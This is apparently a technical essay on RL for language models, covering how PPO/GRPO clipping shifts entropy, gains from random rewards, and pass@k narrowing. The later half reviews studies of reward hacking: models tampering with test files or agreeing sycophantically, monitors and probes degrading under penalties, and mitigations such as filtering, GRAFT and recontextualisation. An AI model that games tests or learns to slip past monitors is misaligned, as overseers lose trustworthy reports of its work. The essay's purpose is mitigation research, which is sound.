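True rewards also change entropy, which makes the effect of clipping hard to isolate. Random rewards avoid this problem. If a coin flip decides each response's reward, the expected policy gradient is zero, so any consistent drift must come from the algorithm.

With random rewards, a token is as likely to have a positive advantage as a negative one, so within the clipping range its upward and downward pushes cancel on average. Clipping removes only the upward pushes when the ratio is above 1.2, and only the downward pushes when it is below 0.8. In both cases, the remaining pushes move the token back towards its earlier probability. Most tokens that pass these bounds are unlikely ones, so the upper bound limits how far the probability of unlikely tokens rises, and the lower bound limits how far it falls.

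In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) prove these two effects for a simplified model, assuming that one token dominates at each position. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training and at 92% of positions after 360 steps. When they trained a model with random initial weights, whose next-token distribution is almost uniform, entropy stayed roughly constant.

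In their random-reward runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, tightening the upper bound lowered entropy and tightening the lower bound raised it. With bounds of 0.8 and 1.2, the upper bound had the larger effect, so entropy fell. One likely reason is that the updates the upper bound clips have weights above 1.2, while those the lower bound clips have weights below 0.8.

They also tested a single update with true rewards. They copied a model and its optimiser state, then changed only the clipping rule for the next update. The lower bound alone raised entropy by 0.0005, and the upper bound alone lowered it by 0.0016. Both bounds together lowered it by 0.0009. These changes are tiny, but a run makes hundreds or thousands of updates.

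Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to compare algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy stayed flat with two methods that don't clip, RLOO and REBEL. It changed considerably with PPO and GRPO, and GRPO improved the model with one random seed but made it worse with another. In a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start, while the plain policy gradient did not.

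### Does the drift explain gains from random rewards?

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result with random rewards. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-flip rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards.

The researchers suggest that clipping reinforces habits the model already has. One such habit was reasoning in Python code, which the model wrote but couldn't run. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, and those responses were correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share containing code to as much as 95.6%. When the researchers disabled clipping, either directly or by making only one update per batch, code use didn't increase in the same way and accuracy didn't reliably improve. But the unclipped runs varied widely between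 seeds, and some improved by chance.

Reinforcing a habit helps only if the model is good at it. When Shao and colleagues made every response begin with a promise to use Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 49.4% to 64.4%, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. Random rewards also didn't help most Llama and OLMo models, and made some worse. Yet Park and colleagues found that random rewards lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models alike, so lower entropy isn't enough to improve accuracy.

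In December 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues challenged the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They trained the same model with Shao and colleagues' settings and found that clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy often improved in unclipped runs and could decline in clipped ones.

Chen and colleagues also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping changes. This is weak evidence against the original explanation, because with random rewards the unclipped part averages out over many batches and the effect of clipping doesn't. Their training runs are better evidence, but they can't settle the question because there are only a few and results vary so much between seeds.

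They propose instead that stronger models benefit because random rewards misdirect less of the credit that correct responses should receive. Without clipping, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had no similar gain. However, the average credit for correct responses in their mathematical model is zero at every success rate, so it can explain why strong language models train more steadily on random rewards, but not why they improve.

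Shao and colleagues kept their explanation. In their first version they left the exact mechanism to future work, but they name clipping bias in the abstract of the February 2026 revision.

Memorised test answers may also explain the gains from random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested Qwen2.5 on newly generated arithmetic problems and found that accurate rewards helped but random ones did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

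Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, did find gains on newly generated arithmetic with OLMo-2, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. They also trained two versions of the model on identical responses with identical random rewards. The earlier version came from the end of pre-training, and the later one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had switched to more task-focused data. On responses written by the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7, a difference that the quality of the responses can't explain.

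The gains varied widely between runs and between versions of the model. In ordinary random-reward training, four of eight runs from the later version rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 78%, and the other four contributed little to the average gain. Across twelve versions from that stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

Another test used prompts with a general instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random tokens instead of a problem. The best run's score on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. This suggests that the gains come from general habits, such as working step by step and formatting the answer correctly, but Mao and colleagues leave the mechanism open. The evidence that clipping lowers entropy is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it causes these gains.

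### What does a higher upper bound do?

*DAPO* raised the upper bound on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, a change known as Clip-Higher. A token whose probability grew by the maximum in each batch would then need 16 batches instead of 22 to rise from 0.01 to 0.5. On Qwen2.5-32B, entropy rose and the score on AIME 2024 went from 36% to 38%. *DAPO* kept the lower bound at 0.8 because lowering it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero.

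Park and colleagues removed each bound completely in training runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks and three runs.

| Clipping | Average accuracy | At least one of 32 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds of 0.8 and 1.2 | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No upper bound | 38.2% | 58.5% |
| No lower bound | 35.6% | 50.2% |

Removing the upper bound hardly changed average accuracy, but it made the model more likely to find a correct answer in 32 attempts. The 5-point gain is nearly twice the standard deviation between runs. The gain came from competition problems, and the 32-attempt score on MATH-500 was slightly lower. Across 15 combinations of bounds on a smaller model, entropy correlated strongly with the 32-attempt score but not clearly with average accuracy.

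A higher bound may only postpone entropy collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of a series of training runs, reports that raising the bound delayed the collapse long enough to seem like a fix. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) also found that fixed bounds controlled entropy too crudely to prevent collapse. A higher bound has no effect in strictly on-policy training, where every ratio is 1.

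Higher entropy does not always mean that training is going well. According to *POPE* (2026), a higher clipping bound can raise entropy on hard problems without teaching the model the rare correct response. A few updates can't make the whole response likely, but they do make some of its words more likely. These include words such as "Wait" and "maybe", which can be followed by many different continuations. In *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026), a tighter lower bound raised the entropy of SmolLM3-3B, but training still collapsed.

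### Does lower entropy mean lost abilities?

A model may become more accurate on average while losing answers it used to find occasionally. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 61%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes published declines in pass@k to this kind of split, in which the model comes to solve some problems almost every time and others almost never.

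*The Invisible Leash* (2025) tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model during DAPO training. Its pass@256 on 675 problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%, even though DAPO uses the higher upper clipping bound. Within 256 attempts, the final model failed on 61 problems that the original had solved, and solved only 5 that the original had not.

Solutions can also become less varied even when the model still solves the problem. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026). After training with a version of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22. The number of distinct solutions fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across three algorithms. Replay reversed this decline without making the model less accurate.

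Clipping may not be the main cause of these losses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the risk is concentrated on prompts whose correct answers are rare. Most groups for such a prompt contain only failures, while updates from other prompts continue to sharpen the model. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) also attributes the losses to interference between prompts. In its experiments, pass@256 fell below the original model's after about 300 steps, as learning some problems made correct solutions to others less likely.

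The policy gradient itself favours common correct answers over rare ones. On the earlier toy prompt, responses B and D are both correct, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05. The exact on-policy update raises B's logit by 0.195 and D's by only 0.033, so B becomes even more likely relative to D, although both earn the same reward. A model that always answered B would have the highest possible average reward.

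Some narrowing therefore comes from the reward itself, since making wrong answers less likely usually lowers entropy. When Park and colleagues removed the upper bound, entropy rose with random rewards but still fell with true ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* describes sharpening as desirable where the model's most common answer is already correct. Sharpening does harm mainly when users will generate many responses and can pick out a correct one, because even a rare success is then useful.

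Training sometimes raises pass@k. Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Job*, chose training problems similar to the test problems and raised Qwen3-8B's pass@8 on AIME 2025 from 40% to 62%. Pass@k also rose at larger k. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that ordinary training enabled the model to solve some previously unsolved problems within 256 attempts, but that it lost the ability to solve some of these between the second and twentieth passes through the data. Stopping earlier might therefore preserve abilities that a higher clipping bound would not.

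## Can filtering out a bad behaviour leave it in place?

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task, as when a coding model makes its tests pass without solving the problem. Because the reward for such a response is false, a trainer may drop the response. But a dropped response is treated as if it had earned the average reward, which is more than a genuine attempt that fails would earn.

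Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its responses and, independently, takes a shortcut in 10% of them. Taking the shortcut always gets the full reward. A response that takes the shortcut without solving the problem is a hack. The table shows the effective reward for each kind of response.

| Response | Share | No filter | Hacks dropped | Hacks scored as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem, no shortcut | 18% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
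| Fails, no shortcut | 72% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solves the problem and takes the shortcut | 2% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hack | 8% | 1 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Average with the shortcut | 10% | 1 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Average without it | 90% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The filter in the fourth column makes no mistakes, yet the shortcut still scores 0.37 on average and honest work scores 0.20. The whole gap arises because hacks count as average instead of as failures. This is informative selection, because every shortcut response that survives the filter is correct, which makes the shortcut look like a sign of good work. Scoring hacks as failures closes the gap, and a larger penalty would make the shortcut score lower than honest work.

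Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, ran this test on Qwen3-4B with programming problems. Without any monitor, hacks came to outnumber correct responses in all ten runs. When they used the true labels to drop every hack from the training data, this still happened in four of ten runs. The remaining data included failed attempts at the hack and correct solutions that also attempted it. They conclude that without a penalty the model doesn't learn that the hack is the bad behaviour.

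Dropping therefore helped, and part of the failure lies in the definition of a hack, since a label covering every attempt would have removed both kinds. But a broader label still wouldn't teach the model to avoid hacking. Take a prompt with one correct response, one wrong response and one rare hack that the trainer always drops. The update raises the correct response's logit, lowers the wrong one's and leaves the hack's alone. If p is the success rate among the kept responses, the hack's log-probability changes in proportion to

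p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

The hack's probability rises whenever p is below one half, because the wrong response then loses more probability than the correct one gains, and the difference goes to the hack. On hard problems, a hack can therefore become more likely even when all samples of it are filtered out of the update.

Wong and colleagues found that easier problems reduced hacking. When the model's initial accuracy on the training set was 49% instead of 20%, hacking took over in only six of ten unmonitored runs. They suggest that frequent correct answers give the model something better to learn. These runs used no filtering, so they support the formula only indirectly.

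### Dropping or penalising with an imperfect monitor

Outside experiments, there are no true labels for which samples are hacks, and a monitor misses some of them. Dropping a flagged hack has the same effect as giving it the average reward, while a missed hack gets the full reward. Hacks therefore get more than the average reward overall as long as the monitor misses any. Penalising flagged hacks instead can bring the mean reward across all hacks below the average.

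In Wong and colleagues' programming tasks, a response earned 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed the tests. They simulated a monitor that flagged hacks with 90% accuracy and made its mistakes at random, and the usual penalty for a flagged response was 3. With this penalty, a hack earned 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, assuming 35% of honest attempts succeed. If the trainer dropped flagged responses instead, a hack would count as about 1.75 and an honest attempt as 1.55, so training would still favour hacking.

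Penalties have their own drawback, because they also fall on honest responses flagged by mistake. Before hacking starts, every flag is a mistake of this kind. A penalised honest response earns less reward than an equally good unflagged one, so training pushes the model to change whatever triggers the monitor. Dropping flagged responses creates no such pressure on average if the flags are unrelated to correctness, because a dropped honest response is treated as if it had earned the average reward.

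This may explain the one clear advantage that Wong and colleagues found for dropping flagged responses. They tested two kinds of monitor: a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and a judge, which is a second language model that reads the response. Training with a penalty on flagged responses made the probe less reliable. Dropping those responses prevented this completely, although some runs still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Dropping had no benefit with judges.

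They then combined dropping with a much more sensitive probe. In a medical chat task, the hack was to agree with a patient's wrong suggestion. The probe caught 75% of these responses in a validation set but also flagged 48% of the harmless ones. Dropping everything it flagged and using easier questions cut the hacking rate by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. The original probe, with a penalty and a stricter threshold, had not reduced hacking. In a third task, writing biographies, the same changes cut hacking by only 9 points, and switching to dropping made the result slightly worse.

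A filter this broad discards about half of the honest work, which shrinks the batch and leaves more groups with nothing to compare. Penalising that work would be worse because it would distort the reward. It is therefore better to drop flagged samples when the monitor raises many false alarms, and to penalise them when it rarely does.

Neither tool works on a hack that the monitor never flags. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained a 135-million-parameter model on six toy tasks, with monitors built to catch some forms of hacking and miss others. Dropping and penalising both nearly eliminated the forms that the monitors caught but left high rates of the forms they missed.

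Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new parameters to the model, lets flagged responses update only one of them, and removes that set after training. The reward never depends on the monitor that flags responses, so the model gains nothing by avoiding flags. On arithmetic puzzles with Qwen3-8B, 1.6% of the final model's responses were hacks, compared with 4.7% before training, and its success rate rose from 60% to 79%. Penalizing responses flagged by the same monitor left hacks in more than a quarter of responses. GRAFT often did worse than penalties on the toy tasks themselves, partly because useful skills can end up in the parameters that it removes.

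Ward and colleagues also leave flagged responses out of the baseline. This is appropriate here because the dropped rewards are false, although for most filters it is better to compute the baseline before dropping anything. In a group with four hacks, one correct answer and three wrong ones, the whole-group average is 0.625. The correct answer would get an advantage of +0.375 and each wrong one −0.625, so the kept advantages would add up to −1.5. Without the hacks, the average is 0.25, and the advantages are +0.75 and −0.25, which add up to zero across the four kept answers.

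### Why do other experiments rank the two differently?

Discarding worked clearly better than penalising in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026). The agents, which are not language models, use a store of past experience to estimate the future reward of each available action, and usually take the action with the highest estimate. Before storing a surprising new experience, an agent simulates further training with and without it. The agent discards the experience if its current estimates rate the result of training with it lower than the result of training without it.

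In a small grid world, storing the rejected experiences with a large negative reward worked less well than discarding them. The penalty also discouraged hacking inside the simulations, so they no longer showed where a new experience of the same kind would lead. This weakened the detector, much as a penalty had weakened Wong and colleagues' probe.

The result also depends on how these agents learn. They don't compare a response with the average of its group, so a discarded experience doesn't count as average. Discarding it leaves the estimates where earlier training on hack-free experience put them. Without that earlier training, the method did no better than an unprotected agent.

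In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that a different kind of filtering was effective. They introduced the puzzles that Ward and colleagues later used, in which a model can either find an arithmetic expression or tamper with the files that check it. Before reinforcement learning, they trained models on 15,599 solutions written by a stronger model, about 1.2% of which were hacks. Only two of eight models learned to hack without this earlier training, but more did with it, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking in 96% of its responses.

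When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the starting data, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning and the true success rate reached about 78%, the highest of any treatment. Penalties during reinforcement learning kept hacking below 20% while true performance kept improving. Prompts that forbade tampering also suppressed hacking, but the stricter prompt reduced the true success rate to zero. They didn't test dropping hacks during reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their study how that compares with penalties.

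The success of clean starting data fits the other results if the outcome depends on whether the model ever tries the behaviour. Ward and colleagues repeated the contaminated preparation with Qwen3-8B and measured a hacking rate of 4.7% before reinforcement learning. At that rate, 54% of groups of 16 contain at least one hack. At 0.1%, fewer than 2% would, and the model might learn to solve the problem before it found the shortcut. Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 examples, and three small models began hacking earlier with 10% or 20% hacks than with 5%.

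Removing every hack from the training data keeps the data from teaching a model to hack, but it doesn't remove a tendency the model already has. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded coding sessions, after removing every session that contained a hack. When a prompt then told the model to cheat, it did so on about 30% of tasks, the same as before training. A version trained with GRAFT on unfiltered sessions never cheated when given the same instruction. Each method had only one run, and refusing to cheat on request isn't always desirable.

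How common the behaviour is at the start therefore seems to determine whether filtering is enough. Khalifa and colleagues' contamination test is the best evidence for this, because it varied only that. The cases a detector misses limit both dropping flagged samples and penalising them, but its false alarms and its tendency to degrade under penalties favour dropping. The kind of learner explains part of the grid-world result. Since the studies also differ in tasks and model sizes, they can't show how much each factor contributes.

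### Selecting responses with a reward model

A trainer can also filter without targeting a specific bad behaviour, by generating several responses and training only on the one that a reward model scores highest. The rejected responses then have no influence on training, so any behaviour that the reward model does not penalise stays in the data.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested filtering on models deliberately trained to misbehave. One group hacked rewards. Another showed emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that follows from narrow training on harmful examples. A third relied on misleading cues in restaurant reviews, and a fourth sycophantically agreed with users who gave wrong answers to mathematics problems. Each model generated responses, then trained by imitation on those that an independently trained reward model chose as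 best. A control group trained on a single response per prompt, with no selection.

| Behaviour | Runs in which selection reduced it | Average change with selection | Average change without selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 13 of 20 | −6.2 points | −7.1 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 15 of 20 | −0.5 points | −0.8 points |
| Misleading cues | 8 of 20 | +1.7 points | +1.2 points |
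| Sycophancy | 2 of 20 | +1.5 points | −0.7 points |

The fall in reward hacking is not statistically significant, and it was about as large without selection. Training on the model's own responses seems to have caused it, so it isn't evidence that the reward model screens out hacking. The increase in sycophancy is small but very consistent, and it didn't appear in the control group. However, the control group's responses always used the model's most likely next token, while selection needs varied responses, so the sampling method may account for some of the difference.

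Africa and Mani prove that choosing the top-scoring response makes a behaviour more common if higher-scoring responses are more likely to show it, and that choosing from more candidates increases it further. This is the covariance rule for informative selection, where the reward model's score determines which responses are kept. A reward model that gives agreeable answers higher scores would therefore increase sycophancy. But in most of the cases they measured, which used other scoring methods, the score had little relation to misbehaviour, so they doubt that this effect explains most of their results.

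Selection is also weak against a behaviour that is already common. The sycophantic models agreed with wrong answers 78% of the time on average before this stage. If a model were sycophantic in 78% of its responses, three independent samples would all be sycophantic 47% of the time, leaving no honest response to select.

These experiments used imitation. Reinforcement learning with a baseline also trains the model to make low-scoring responses less likely, so the results may not carry over to it. They do apply to pipelines that alternate between generating responses and imitating the best ones. Developers of those pipelines should measure sycophancy before and after each round.

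### Sampling under one instruction and training under another

The remaining approach keeps every response and reward but changes the prompt. In inoculation prompting, the trainer adds an instruction during training that permits or requests the bad behaviour, aiming for the model to associate the behaviour with the instruction, and removes the instruction before release. Recontextualisation, which Azarbal and colleagues introduced in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification* (2025), adds the instruction only for the update. According to Ward and colleagues, the model generates its responses without the instruction, and the trainer then updates it as though the prompt had included the instruction.

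This is deliberate off-policy training. If x is the plain prompt and x′ is the prompt with permission to hack, the average update is

Σ π(y | x) · A(y) · ∇log π(y | x′)

where A is the advantage. The behaviour policy is the model under x and the target policy is the model under x′. Suppose the model hacks 2% of the time under the plain prompt and 60% of the time with permission. A hack earns 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.35 on average.

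| Method | Hacks among the responses | Average push on the hack's logit under x′ |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | 60% | +0.156 |
| Recontextualisation | 2% | +0.013 |
| Recontextualisation with exact importance weights | 2%, each with a weight of 30 | +0.156 |

Importance weights would therefore undo the method. They count each hack 30 times and each honest response 0.41 times, which restores the mix the model would have written with permission to hack. The average update is then the same as inoculation prompting's, with an effective sample size of about 6% of the responses. In the *Off-Context GRPO* experiment with extra guidance in the prompt, weights prevented a collapse because they recovered the objective the developers wanted, but here they would recover one that rewards hacking.

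The weights also can't turn the update into ordinary training under the plain prompt. They change how much each response counts, but the gradient is still taken through the model's probabilities under x′. Recontextualisation still rewards the occasional hack, but under a prompt that permits it, so the benefit depends on how little of the learned hacking carries over to the plain prompt. That can't be calculated from the formula, because it depends on how the model generalises.

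The mismatch also makes the result sensitive to constants added to the advantage, which would otherwise cancel out. By the rule for such constants, a positive one pulls the model under x′ towards its behaviour under x, which is mostly honest. In the example, a constant above 0.022 reverses the push towards hacking, and a negative constant strengthens it. Unequal response lengths can produce constants of this size when the loss averages over tokens.

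Clipping can also change the method by accident. If the denominator of the ratio is the probability recorded during sampling, a hack's ratio is 30, and clipping removes its gradient when its advantage is positive. To avoid this, the trainer has to compute the denominator under x′ too.

Azarbal and colleagues report that recontextualisation reduces this kind of misbehaviour without any change to the reward. Results are mixed for inoculation prompting, the most similar method. Khalifa and colleagues found that it nearly eliminated hacking once they removed the instruction, but it lowered true performance early in training, and performance only partly recovered. Ward and colleagues found that it reduced hacking on the same puzzles but did not eliminate it. When only half of their prompts allowed a hack, it did as well as GRAFT, possibly because the model could still practise the real task on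 the other half.
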